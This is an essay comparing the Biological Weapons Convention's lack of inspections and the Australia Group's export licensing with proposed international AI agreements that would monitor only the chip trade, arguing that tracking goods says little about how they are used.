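# What the Australia Group and the Biological Weapons Convention show about AI agreements that monitor only the chip trade

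## Background: watching trade and watching activity

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among 42 countries and the European Union, works alongside it. Its members require export licenses for germs, toxins, chemicals and equipment that could contribute to a biological or chemical weapons program. Membership does not give anyone the right to inspect a buyer's laboratory.

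Artificial intelligence has recently raised a similar problem. Developers train the most capable AI models on large clusters of specialized chips, a small number of companies make those chips, and the United States has restricted their export since 2022. The chip trade is therefore an attractive place to enforce an international limit on AI. It is unclear, however, whether governments can police a ban by tracking goods from country to country without monitoring how they are used on arrival.

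### Two kinds of watching

Trade monitoring means using licenses, customs records and supplier reports to track goods as they cross borders. Activity verification means checking what a facility does through inspections, instruments, or records that the inspected party must provide. A trade-only regime is an arrangement that monitors trade without verifying activity.

Diplomats tend to use "verification" more loosely. A panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007) defined it as collecting and analyzing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. A customs record can count under that definition if it bears on the obligation in question. For example, a record of forty fermenters entering a country is good evidence about a promise not to import fermenters, but poor evidence about a promise not to grow anthrax in them. The panel acknowledged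 that where states buy or develop goods with both civilian and military uses, violations "may not be detectable or confirmable as illicit".

Trade monitoring is appealing because it requires so little from the country under suspicion. An exporting government can demand paperwork from its own companies under its own law, and the buyer's government need not agree to anything. Activity verification needs the inspected country's consent, which is hard to get. Mark Daley, who works on AI and strategy at Western University in Canada, explains the difficulty in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on arms control and AI. Drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, he writes that the access that reassures one side also shows it things it could exploit in a later crisis. A trade-only regime avoids this problem, but it misses whatever never crosses a monitored border and whatever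 happens after delivery.

A ban can be verified without inspectors when the forbidden activity is easy to recognize from outside. The best example is the Cold War missile talks, which Vaynman and Volpe describe in *Dual Use Deception*. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted inspectors at both Soviet missile sites and space-launch sites, because the two programs shared boosters and launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Over the following years the two kinds of rocket became easier to distinguish. Missiles went into hardened silos, while space rockets became larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive supporting infrastructure. By the arms limitation talks of the 1970s, the Americans had stopped asking for inspections because they could tell the two apart by satellite. This was still activity verification, because the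 satellites photographed the silos themselves and nobody tried to estimate the size of the Soviet missile force from shipments of steel.

### One fermenter, one rack of chips

A fermenter is a tank in which microorganisms grow under controlled conditions. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and it is the standard example of a dual-use item, a good with both peaceful and prohibited uses. An export license can record the fermenter's maker, volume and price and the buyer's address, and all of those details can remain true while the contents of the tank change from month to month.

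A rack of AI chips has the same property. Its owner may use it to run a finished model for customers one week, then connect it to thousands of similar chips the next week for a training run, the computation that produces a new AI model, which engineers measure in total arithmetic operations (FLOP). The chips and their sales record are the same in both weeks. Daley adds that a single cluster may do permitted research, commercial work, intelligence analysis and military work, so even a monitor who knew where every chip was would not know what the chips were computing.

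Vaynman and Volpe try to assess how much this ambiguity matters for agreements in general by sorting 24 weapons technologies along two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the civilian economy. Low distinguishability means an agreement needs more monitoring, because a violation inside an ordinary factory can look like civilian work. High integration makes that monitoring riskier to allow, because an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated falls in what they call a "dead zone", where they expect agreements to fail. They place biological technology since 1953 in this zone and count the Convention, which has no verification protocol, as moderate support for their theory.

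Vaynman and Volpe, however, give chemical weapons the same scores as biological ones: hard to distinguish from civilian technology, little integrated into armed forces, and deeply integrated into civilian industry. Yet chemical weapons have a treaty with intrusive inspections. The physical nature of a technology therefore cannot by itself explain why biological weapons have no such inspections, and Vaynman and Volpe say they do not regard technology as decisive. Daley, who draws on their work, also blames ordinary politics for the failure to add inspections to the Convention, including disputes over commercial secrets, biodefense and export controls. The safer reading is that a dual-use technology makes inspections more necessary and harder to get, but not impossible.

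Applying the theory to AI chips takes some care because the data set covers weapons and the platforms that carry them, and deliberately leaves out components such as microprocessors. Vaynman and Volpe expect that most of the technologies they left out would score as indistinguishable and highly integrated. That sounds right for chips, but they did not test it. Daley places large-scale computing "uneasily between" missiles and biology. Thousands of advanced chips in one place draw a lot of power and need cooling and fast networks, so a big training cluster is much easier to find than a room with a fermenter in it, but about as hard to interpret once found.

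### Denying goods and assuring partners

Much of the confusion about trade monitoring comes from treating two aims, denial and assurance, as one. The Australia Group began with denial. In early 1984 a United Nations team found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had obtained at least some of the ingredients through legitimate trade. Several countries responded with export controls, but the controls differed, and buyers soon began exploiting the gaps. In June 1985 fifteen countries met in Brussels to align their rules. According to the group's official history, they wanted to make existing export controls more effective against the spread of chemical weapons.

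The export controls did not require a promise from Iraq. An exporter may ask a buyer for assurances about a particular sale, but the buyer's government is not a party to the arrangement and has no obligations under it. The controls also do some good if they make a weapons program slower or more expensive, even if the program continues.

An arms control agreement has a different purpose. Each party gives something up on condition that the others do too, so each needs reason to believe that the others have kept their word. Denial can succeed completely without providing that reason. A government that refuses to sell a rival any advanced equipment may set the rival back by years without learning what goes on in the rival's laboratories.

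Monitoring that finds nothing reassures a government only to the extent that it would have detected cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its partner is cheating, and that its monitoring would catch a cheat with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the monitoring finds nothing, the probability of cheating falls to *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If the initial probability is 30 percent, monitoring that would catch nine cheats in ten lowers it to about 4 percent, while monitoring that would catch one in ten lowers it only to about 28 percent. Monitoring that cannot detect the forbidden activity at all leaves it at 30 percent.

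How much remaining doubt to accept is a political decision. Daley recalls the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and the governments could not agree on how much of that uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the category that needed intrusive checking.

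Some people would object to the word "denial". Kelle's *CBW export controls* describes a debate in which critics portray chemical and biological export controls as a strategy for withholding technology, while Western governments answer that they are carrying out a treaty duty not to transfer the means of making weapons. Their answer has a basis in the Convention, which forbids its parties to help anyone else acquire biological weapons. But even on that reading, a license refusal shows only that the exporting state is keeping its own promise not to help, and leaves open what the importing state is doing at home.

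The Group's members recognized from the outset that licensing is no substitute for strict and universal observance of the treaties, according to *20 Years of Australia Group Cooperation* (2005), by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, came to a similar view in *Arms Control* (1993). It judged that export controls on biological items would have limited effect, that they worked best alongside an agreement such as the Convention, and that the Convention might itself need some form of verification. The Convention has no such verification. Arms Control Today's *BWC Won't Harm Export Controls, GAO Says* reported in 2003 that it still lacked any legally binding mechanism to monitor compliance.

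### The order of events

The Soviet Union committed the largest known violation of the Convention. The main civilian arm of its weapons program was Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose cover story was peaceful biotechnology. Given the dates, Biopreparat could not have evaded the Australia Group, which exists to stop biological weapons programs from buying what they need.

| Date | Event |
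|---|---|
| April 1972 | The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and other states sign the Biological Weapons Convention |
| Early 1970s | The Soviet government founds Biopreparat |
| March 1975 | The Convention enters into force |
| June 1985 | The Australia Group meets for the first time, to discuss chemical weapons |
| October 1989 | Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a Biopreparat institute, defects to Britain |
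| June 1990 | The Australia Group adopts its first biological guidelines |
| June 1993 | The Group completes its package of controls on biological agents and equipment |
| October 2022 | The United States begins restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China |

Sources differ on some of these dates. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that a secret edict ordered the creation of Biopreparat in 1971, before the Convention was signed, whereas the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* gives the founding year as 1973, after the signing. Zilinskas also dates Pasechnik's defection to March 1989. The October date comes from Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, and University of Maryland slides on the program's history (2013) also give it. Whichever dates are right, Biopreparat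 was more than ten years old when the Australia Group first met, and Pasechnik defected before the Group adopted its first biological guidelines.

The Australia Group had biological weapons on its agenda in December 1989, but only to exchange information and policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology of its meetings. Guidelines followed in June 1990. In 1992 members agreed on a list of germs to control, and a year later on the full package of controls on agents and equipment. Members have attributed these steps to growing evidence that dual-use materials were reaching biological weapons programs. It would be a mistake to read the change as a response to Pasechnik, whose account Britain was sharing quietly with the United States.

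From 1975 to 1990, the Soviet program faced a ban without inspections and no Australia Group controls on biological goods, so its record is evidence only about the ban. According to the University of Maryland slides, the Soviet Union cheated successfully for 18 years because the ban lacked verification. This was also about as hard a test as a ban could face, since the Soviet Union was a closed superpower with a large industry of its own and, by Zilinskas's account, was already in violation on the day it signed. A smaller or more open country might have found the same ban harder to evade.

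If the Australia Group's biological lists had existed in 1975, what the Group saw would have depended on how much of Biopreparat's equipment came from abroad, and from whom. One clue, from the University of Maryland slides, is that the largest fermenters came from East Germany. Those tanks crossed a border, but between two Warsaw Pact allies that did not belong to the Group, so no member's licensing office would have handled the paperwork.

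### No agreement yet on AI

There is even less evidence on AI, because as of December 2026 no international agreement limits the training of AI models. The evidence consists of proposals and national chip controls. The American controls are a clear case of denial, because the United States restricts what China can buy and China has promised nothing in return. Even if they slowed Chinese developers, that would not show that chip records could reassure the parties to a treaty.

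The proposals are meant to provide assurance. Daley gives a deliberately demanding example, an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and would ban any run of that size that was undeclared or unmonitored. His scheme would compare chip inventories with other evidence, but it relies mainly on activity verification. Laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators would have to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint technical body could request access when the evidence pointed to a breach. Daley presents the scheme as conditional on both governments wanting early warning of each other's progress more than they want to keep their own progress secret, and he does not claim to know that they do.

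## The Biological Weapons Convention and its missing inspections

Five of the Biological Weapons Convention's fifteen articles affect how anyone would learn of a breach. In Article I, each party promises never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The article does not list forbidden germs. A laboratory may lawfully grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not in quantities that the work cannot justify. Diplomats call this rule a general-purpose criterion. Its great merit is that it automatically covers newly designed pathogens.

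Article III forbids the parties to transfer such things to anyone, or to help anyone acquire them. But Article X commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and developing states have long complained that export controls break that promise. Nobody has the authority to settle the argument. *BWC Article X* (2025), a study of cooperation under the treaty, points out that each party decides for itself what the article requires.

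A government that suspects another of cheating can use Articles V or VI. Article V commits the parties to consult each other, and they have held two formal consultative meetings, one in 1997 at Cuba's request and one in 2022 at Russia's. Article VI lets a party complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may then investigate. Any of the Council's five permanent members, which included the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation. Only Russia has used Article VI in half a century. It made a debunked claim about laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, and the Council opened no investigation. Neither article gives anyone a right to enter a laboratory. Lucas Fluegel, a biotechnology specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the treaty a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025).

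### Why a ban on purposes is hard to check

The same fermenter can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons plant, so compliance with Article I depends on what the owners intend to do with the product. Outsiders have to infer that intention from clues, nearly all of which are inside the plant. For example, a plant that is supposed to make veterinary vaccine may have tanks far too large for the country's herds, or its staff may dry and mill the product into particles small enough to inhale, a step that an injected vaccine does not need.

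Limits on quantity work tolerably well for chemical weapons but are harder to apply to germs, which reproduce. The Chemical Weapons Convention also defines its ban by purpose, but its members have added lists of chemicals and permitted amounts, which give inspectors something to measure. Russia has proposed using lists of germs and toxins in the same way, according to a chapter on verification by James Revill of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025), edited by Lele. Such lists go out of date quickly, and a culture that doubles every half hour grows about 16,000-fold in seven hours. Given enough space and nutrients, one gram can become sixteen kilograms in that time, so a plant could be under any legal limit when the inspectors leave in the afternoon and far over it by the next morning.

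### What the drafters left out

Britain, which began the push for a separate treaty on biological weapons, told the Geneva disarmament conference in August 1968 that it could not offer a fully effective system of verification, and that devising one was "beyond the wit of man". Documents from the time show that the superpowers did not strike inspectors out of an early draft.

Britain proposed a way to investigate complaints. CBW Events' *July 2019 selections* (2019), part of a chronology of chemical and biological arms control, reproduces the British draft of 10 July 1969. Under that draft, a state that believed it had suffered a biological attack could ask the UN Secretary-General directly for an investigation. Under a companion Security Council resolution, the Secretary-General would have had to prepare in advance so that an investigation could start without delay. A state that only suspected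 another of making or stockpiling weapons had to take its complaint to the Council, and the Secretary-General would investigate only if the Council asked. The draft did not mention site visits, although an inquiry into an attack could hardly have succeeded without them.

Eleven days later a member of the House of Commons asked whether the draft could allow for action before a complaint. Fred Mulley, the minister responsible, offered to look at the idea but was not hopeful. According to Hansard (1969), the record of parliamentary debates, he answered that because of the nature of the weapons, no advance inspection could guarantee that nobody was making them illicitly. Hardly any inspection system could meet that standard, and it is more useful to ask how much cheating a system would catch.

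The Soviet Union tabled its own draft in March 1971. Kissinger (1971), in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, a memorandum to President Nixon, noted that neither draft provided for on-site verification and explained why every American agency accepted this. To work, inspections would have to be "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". Biological weapons were also of doubtful military use, so complaint procedures would be enough. Kissinger added that it was in the American interest to bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted alone. Nixon had ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, so the United States would give up nothing more under the treaty and would gain even from unverified promises by other countries.

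That argument was sensible for a country in that position, but it is much less persuasive when each party gives up something valuable only if the others do too. The point about military usefulness also depended on Moscow seeing the weapons as Washington did, but the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat at about this time.

On 5 August 1971 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts that dropped the direct route for complaints to the Secretary-General and Britain's explicit ban on use. The complaint article, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-2, Documents on Arms Control, 1969-1972*, obliges the parties to cooperate with any investigation the Security Council may undertake. When a member of Parliament asked the government to restore both dropped provisions, the minister Joseph Godber replied that the text was the best compromise available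 and that reopening it could put the whole treaty at risk (Hansard, 1971).

The loss was limited because the Secretary-General's route covered only the use of biological weapons. The major Soviet violation was secret development and production. Even under the British draft, a complaint about that would have gone to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

### Declarations, experts and a failed protocol

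France and Sweden objected to the lack of verification at the time, Revill writes, and accusations of cheating soon strengthened the complaint. At the treaty's first review conference, in 1980, the United States raised an incident at a Soviet military institute in Sverdlovsk. At the second, in 1986, several governments brought up "yellow rain", an alleged toxin weapon in Southeast Asia.

The parties first tried to make up for the missing inspections in 1986, when they agreed to exchange yearly declarations known as confidence-building measures. They expanded the declarations in 1991. Governments fill in standard forms on subjects such as high-containment laboratories, biodefense programs, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. In most years, fewer than half of the parties have filed. Many small states lack the staff to do the paperwork, so a missing form is weak evidence of a violation.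 A completed form is not much better evidence of compliance, because no one is responsible for checking it against the laboratories it describes.

In 1991 the parties could not agree on whether the Convention was verifiable, so they asked government experts to study the question from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Its criteria included whether a measure could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work and how it would affect commercial secrets. Some measures would have kept monitors at a distance, using satellite images, surveys of scientific publications, or data on transfers and production. Collecting such data comes close to trade monitoring. Other measures would have sent monitors into plants to interview staff, audit records, take samples or install instruments.

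The experts agreed that they could not rely on any one measure, but concluded that some of the 21 measures would strengthen the Convention. A paper from the 1994 BWC Special Conference, which considered their report, recalled their finding that a combination of on-site and off-site measures could yield useful information. This modest result undercut the older claim that nothing could be done. In 1993, governments thus had a study in which trade data was one input among many.

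The 1994 conference set up an Ad Hoc Group to negotiate. Its mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2025) reproduce, was to consider measures, "including possible verification measures", for inclusion "as appropriate" in a legally binding instrument. D. B. Venkatesh Varma, who negotiated for India from 1997 to 2000, recalls in his chapter of Lele's collection that the main delegations read those words very differently from the start.

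By the late 1990s the group had the outline of a protocol, partly modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would have declared relevant facilities, and a new international organization would have visited them regularly and could have investigated suspicious sites. Yet in early 2001, after 23 sessions, the draft still had more than a thousand bracketed passages marking disagreements. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, tried to speed up the talks with a 210-page compromise text. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected both the text and the approach behind it, and the negotiations ended without a protocol.

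Varma describes several American motives. The United States wanted to protect its very large biotechnology and biodefense sectors, and it believed it could monitor the programs that worried it with its own intelligence. American officials also argued that chemical weapons depend on precursors with a recognizable infrastructure that inspectors can catalog, while biology has nothing comparable. Varma attributes the failure to other governments as well. Russia insisted on definitions and thresholds and opposed investigations of unusual outbreaks. China, India, Pakistan and Iran wanted the protocol to set common criteria for national export controls, which Western exporters would not accept. European governments wanted visits to verify declarations, but the United States would agree to visits only for transparency. It is therefore far from clear that the text would have won consensus even without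 Mahley's speech.

Later administrations kept the American policy. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Obama Bioweapons Strategy Skirts Verification Protocol* (2009) reported that the next president's strategy also left the protocol aside. In 2018, the United States told the other parties that it had re-examined the idea and still thought such a regime would not be an effective way to assure compliance.

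### The case against inspectors

Companies worry that inspections would expose their secrets. A drug maker's most valuable possession may be a microbial strain, which an inspector could carry out of the building on a swab from a tank. But other industries with secrets already accept inspections. Before the pandemic, the chemical weapons inspectorate carried out 241 industry inspections a year, according to Revill, and the International Atomic Energy Agency conducted 2,975 verification missions in 2022. Negotiators can limit what inspectors sample and require them to analyze it on the premises. Such rules would leave some risk, but the two agencies' experience suggests that companies can tolerate it.

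Biodefense is a harder case. A laboratory that studies how an attack might unfold knows which germs its country's vaccines would fail to stop, and no government wants a rival's scientists to learn that. Yet a suspicious rival would most want to look in biodefense laboratories, because they handle dangerous agents lawfully and can give a legitimate reason for storing almost any of them. Exempting these laboratories would leave a large gap in any inspection system. The United States moved toward a middle position in a 2024 working paper, cited by Revill, in which it said it was open to yearly "familiarization visits" with briefings and tours. Because a tour shows visitors less than an inspection would, it would protect more secrets but also reveal less about a violation.

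The number of sites also makes cheating hard to catch. Suppose one of a thousand declared facilities is cheating, and inspectors visit a hundred of them at random each year. If a visit to the guilty site has a 30 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of catching it in any one year is 3 percent. Over ten years the chance rises to about 26 percent, on the generous assumption that a trick that fools one team won't also fool the next. Routine visits will miss any cheating at undeclared sites.

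Supporters of inspections can reply that inspectors would choose some sites from leads, as well as at random. They can visit a particular building because of a defector's story or an odd satellite image, and then the relevant figure is the 30 percent. Even a small risk of a visit forces a cheat to spend money on concealment and to keep more people quiet. UN inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 war pieced together evidence of a hidden biological program, but they had far wider powers than a voluntary treaty is likely to grant.

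Because the odds of detection are low, a clean report from a weak inspectorate might give false confidence to governments that would otherwise have stayed alert. The United States raised this concern in its 2018 remarks and demanded that any binding regime provide "reasonable confidence" that others were keeping their core commitments. The concern has some merit, but it is a reason to state honestly how much an inspection can detect. Governments can also be lulled by a signature or a neatly completed declaration, so leaving inspectors out does not protect them from complacency.

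Much of this dispute concerns facts that governments could test. Revill suggests pilot visits to find out whether such visits raise confidence and what a useful system would cost. The Convention now has a support unit of four people and a yearly budget of about $2.1 million, so governments would have to build any inspectorate almost from nothing.

### The working group since 2022

Verification was off the formal agenda for two decades after 2001. It returned when the United States softened its position in 2021 and the 2022 review conference created a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification among its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any one delegation can block a decision.

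In December 2024 the group came close to agreeing on two new bodies, one to promote peaceful cooperation and one to give scientific advice. The chairman's plan was for the scientific body to spend its first years studying possible verification measures. One delegation then objected that the mandate did not allow a special conference to adopt the two bodies until the group had settled everything else, and the plan stalled. A year later the group again failed to finish. Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that followed, as recounted in *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) on The Trench, a research blog on chemical and biological disarmament.

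The August 2026 session went better after a bad start. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that delegations on the first day declined to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5 percent of the draft report. The group is further from success than that figure suggests, because all of these agreements are provisional and any party may withdraw from them if the report as a whole fails.

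The verification passages are also modest. They would set up another working group, open to all parties, to develop measures. In August delegates settled almost all of the wording on what the new group might discuss, but they were still arguing about whether that could include legally binding measures, and the United States raised questions on this point. Even complete success would produce only a forum for discussing verification, and inspectors would still be a long way off. The current working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

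### An AI system to check compliance

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The mention of verification was a surprise, given the American record since 2001. According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel urged the other parties to use the political opening, even though no expert saw how AI could fill the verification gap by itself.

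The White House published no plan, and American diplomats held a lunchtime event at the December 2025 session instead of submitting a working paper. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench observes that DiNanno did not turn to verification until the last paragraph of his speech, and that he left AI out of that paragraph. The speakers also avoided questions about how anyone would test an AI verification system or maintain trust in it. CBW Events, in its daily reports on the August 2026 session, records no American proposal for such a system.

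Some of DiNanno's ideas are useful. Software can search far more papers, patents, customs records and satellite images than any team of analysts, and it may flag a vaccine plant that has published and sold nothing for ten years. Without access to sites, though, it is limited to information that leaks from a program or that the suspected government chooses to supply. It cannot replace sampling a fermenter or interviewing staff. If a government files false declarations that agree with one another, comparing them will not reveal that they are false.

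Better analysis cannot remove this limit. If a weapons plant and a vaccine plant leave the same external traces, the data contain nothing to distinguish them, however much computing power analysts use. AI helps when the traces differ but people have missed the difference.

Where the traces differ slightly, the software will also raise false alarms. Suppose it monitors 10,000 laboratories, one of which is making weapons. If it always flags that one and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it will flag about 101 laboratories, each with roughly a 1 percent chance of being the one making weapons. Someone would have to visit them to find out which it is, but under the Convention as it stands, a government with these results could only ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council.

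## How Australia Group export licensing works, and its limits

The Australia Group is named after the country that proposed it. According to the twentieth-anniversary history published by Romania's National Agency for Export Controls, several governments began licensing chemical exports in 1984 in response to Iraq's purchases, and Australia suggested in April 1985 that they meet to align their rules. Members began adding biological goods to the controls in 1990.

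India, which joined in 2018, is the newest of the Group's 42 member countries. Kazakhstan declared in 2015 that it would follow the Group's rules without joining, and Albania and Montenegro did the same in 2025. The Australia Group (2026) welcomed the 2025 declarations at its June plenary in Paris.

The members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and nearly all of Europe, but not China or Russia. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002), a review of the four main export control arrangements, already described China as a major supplier, and the Chinese biotechnology industry has grown much larger since then. Brazil, Israel and Singapore, which all have substantial pharmaceutical industries, are also outside the Group. Many non-members use the Group's lists in their own export controls, but they do not take part in the members' exchange of notices about refused sales.

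Australia chairs the Group permanently and hosts its secretariat. Members meet every year, decide by consensus and take on no legal obligations, according to the secretariat's account in *Australia Group*, a chapter in a World Trade Organization guide to export rules. A country that wants to join must belong to both the biological and the chemical weapons conventions, must make, export or transship controlled goods, and must have a licensing system enforced with penalties. Every existing member must also agree to admit it.

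### One order for a fermenter

Suppose a company that makes animal vaccines, in a country outside the Group, asks an American manufacturer for a price on a 500-liter fermenter. The buyer describes its product and gives a delivery address. So far, the only record is the two companies' correspondence, which no one else has. If the manufacturer is uneasy and declines to quote, probably no government will hear of the inquiry.

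The manufacturer next checks whether the product needs a license. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) covers fermenters with an internal volume of 20 liters or more that can grow microorganisms without releasing an aerosol. An early version of the list, reprinted by the National Academies Press, started at 100 liters. The 500-liter tank is well over both thresholds. Ordering it in pieces would do little to avoid the license requirement, because the list also covers components, such as chambers designed for sterilization in place.

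The list has legal force only after a member writes it into national law. The UK government (2025), for instance, prints the letter A beneath each entry in its export list that comes from the Group. The US government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024) illustrates the goods to help officials and companies recognize them.

The manufacturer keeps the classification from this check in its own files. If the classification is wrong, the government may never receive a license application. Software does not yet prevent these errors. In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) report that publicly available AI assistants often misclassify products even when given the legislation and the control lists, because they fail to follow the layers of conditions and exceptions.

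Once the manufacturer finds the fermenter on the list, it applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses dual-use exports. The departments of Defense, Energy and State also help review applications, according to a later GAO report on the bureau. The application names the buyer, the final user, any distributor and the stated purpose. It gives the American government a file on the sale, which no government had before.

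Some exports never generate such a file. Many countries offer general licenses, which cover certain goods going to certain destinations. According to Smith and colleagues, a seller using one keeps its own records and sends the government an initial or aggregate declaration instead of applying for each sale. This saves a great deal of work on low-risk trade, but it gives the government less detail about that trade.

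Officials reviewing the vaccine company's order would use the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015). They would ask whether a 500-liter tank makes sense for the amount of vaccine the company says it produces. They would check whether the distributor can supply an authenticated certificate naming the importer and the final user, and whether this buyer has diverted earlier purchases. They would also consider the biological activities of the buyer's country and the quality of its export controls. Under the guidelines, a government should refuse the export if it judges that the item is meant for a weapons program or that "a significant risk of diversion exists".

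Some of the best information on these points comes from intelligence agencies, so part of the assessment is likely to be secret. The manufacturer learns the outcome and perhaps a general reason for it. Officials can ask the buyer for more documents, but they have no right to inspect the vaccine plant.

They also check whether another member has already turned this buyer down. If Denmark refused to license a similar fermenter for the same company last year and notified the Group, the American officials must consult Denmark before they approve the sale. Both governments will then have a record of the exchange.

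If Denmark, Germany and Japan had each approved a similar fermenter for the company, the American officials would probably not know. GAO found in 2002 that the Group's members reported refusals but not approvals, and the current guidelines provide only for an exchange of "relevant information". A buyer with a plausible story could therefore buy a dozen large fermenters from several members without any of them adding up the total. This is a serious weakness for estimating what a country could produce, because the approved sales are the ones that add to its capacity.

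Before approving the order, the officials should, under the guidelines, satisfy themselves that the buyer does not intend to re-export the fermenter, or that the buyer's government would control any re-export by the same rules. If they can't confirm either, they should get an assurance that the buyer will ask for American consent before passing it to a third country. The Commerce Department keeps the license and the written assurance. The approval also covers the minimum technical information the buyer needs to install, run and repair the machine.

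Finally, the fermenter leaves the factory. The shipping company has freight documents, American customs has an export record, and customs in the importing country has an import record that it need not show to anyone abroad. The manufacturer's engineer may visit to install the fermenter, and could be the only foreigner who ever sees it in place. The guidelines contain no provision for the engineer to report anything.

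### Catch-all controls and the no-undercut rule

A buyer who wants to avoid a license could order thirty 19-liter fermenters. Together they hold 570 liters, more than the single large tank, but none of them is on the list. The Group's experts propose warning industry about fermenters under 20 liters, with "special emphasis on aggregate orders", but a warning does not create a licensing requirement.

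Catch-all controls are meant to cover items that are not on the control lists. Under the Australia Group guidelines, an exporter needs permission to ship an unlisted item if its government has told it that the item may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows the item is intended for such weapons must notify the government, which then decides whether to require a license. Both rules depend on someone suspecting the buyer's purpose. If a university with a good cover story buys thirty small fermenters, neither rule applies and the sale leaves no licensing record.

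In June 2002 the Group became the first of the four export control arrangements to require its members to have catch-all controls. GAO found that these controls varied widely between countries. Some governments had to prove that the exporter had absolute knowledge of a weapons purpose, while others, including the United States, had to prove only that the exporter knew or suspected it. Even under this lower standard, the Commerce Department said it had trouble detecting and prosecuting violations.

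A buyer refused by one country may try another with looser controls, as GAO warned in Senate testimony in 2001. To prevent this, members have agreed to a no-undercut rule, which requires them to consult a partner before licensing an export "essentially identical" to one that partner has denied. For equipment, "essentially identical" means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee (the party due to receive the goods). The duty to consult ends when the original denial expires or the refusing government withdraws it.

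The rule requires the second government to consult the first, but the second still decides whether to approve the export. The rule covers only orders for the same consignee, so if the vaccine company sets up a new firm with a different name and address, officials have to spot the connection themselves. It also excludes denials under catch-all provisions. If Denmark blocks the thirty small fermenters and the buyer goes to Italy, Italy has no duty to consult Denmark. Italy may know about the denial, because the guidelines encourage members to tell each other about catch-all denials, but they do not require it.

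### Where the paper trail ends

The list defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" of a controlled item out of the country, so sales inside a country fall outside the system. A fermenter is a tank with equipment for stirring, aeration and temperature control, and a country with competent makers of dairy or brewing equipment can probably build one. If a company built such a tank and sold it to a neighboring institute, neither step would appear in any member's licensing records. Most dual-use trade within the European Union also moves without individual licenses, and the guidelines let EU members apply the rules in light of their commitments to the Union.

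Export licensing only partly covers second-hand equipment. The list includes used fermenters as well as new ones, so a used tank needs a license to leave a member country. But after delivery, the vaccine company might go bankrupt and its creditors might auction the tank to a local bidder. That sale would not be an export, and the new owner would have made no promise to the American government.

Suppliers outside the Group are harder to control. If the vaccine company buys its fermenter from a Chinese manufacturer, China may require a license under its own law, but the Group's members will not see the application. GAO also reported in 2002 that members of the export control arrangements worried about "secondary proliferation", in which countries that once bought weapons technology learn to make it and sell it to others. Its main example was North Korea's trade in missile technology.

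The guidelines call for officials to judge the end use before shipment but do not provide for any check afterward. An exporting government may arrange its own end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the item is at the place and with the user named in the license. The United States carries out some of these checks. A visit abroad needs the host country's cooperation, and at best it confirms a fermenter's location without showing what has been grown in it.

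Nuclear exporters tie trade to inspections. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, have required a buyer's country to accept International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards at all its nuclear facilities as a condition of supply. These safeguards include inspections and monitoring, even at facilities that never receive the imported item. GAO credits this policy with helping to persuade Argentina and Brazil to accept full safeguards in return for wider access to peaceful nuclear cooperation.

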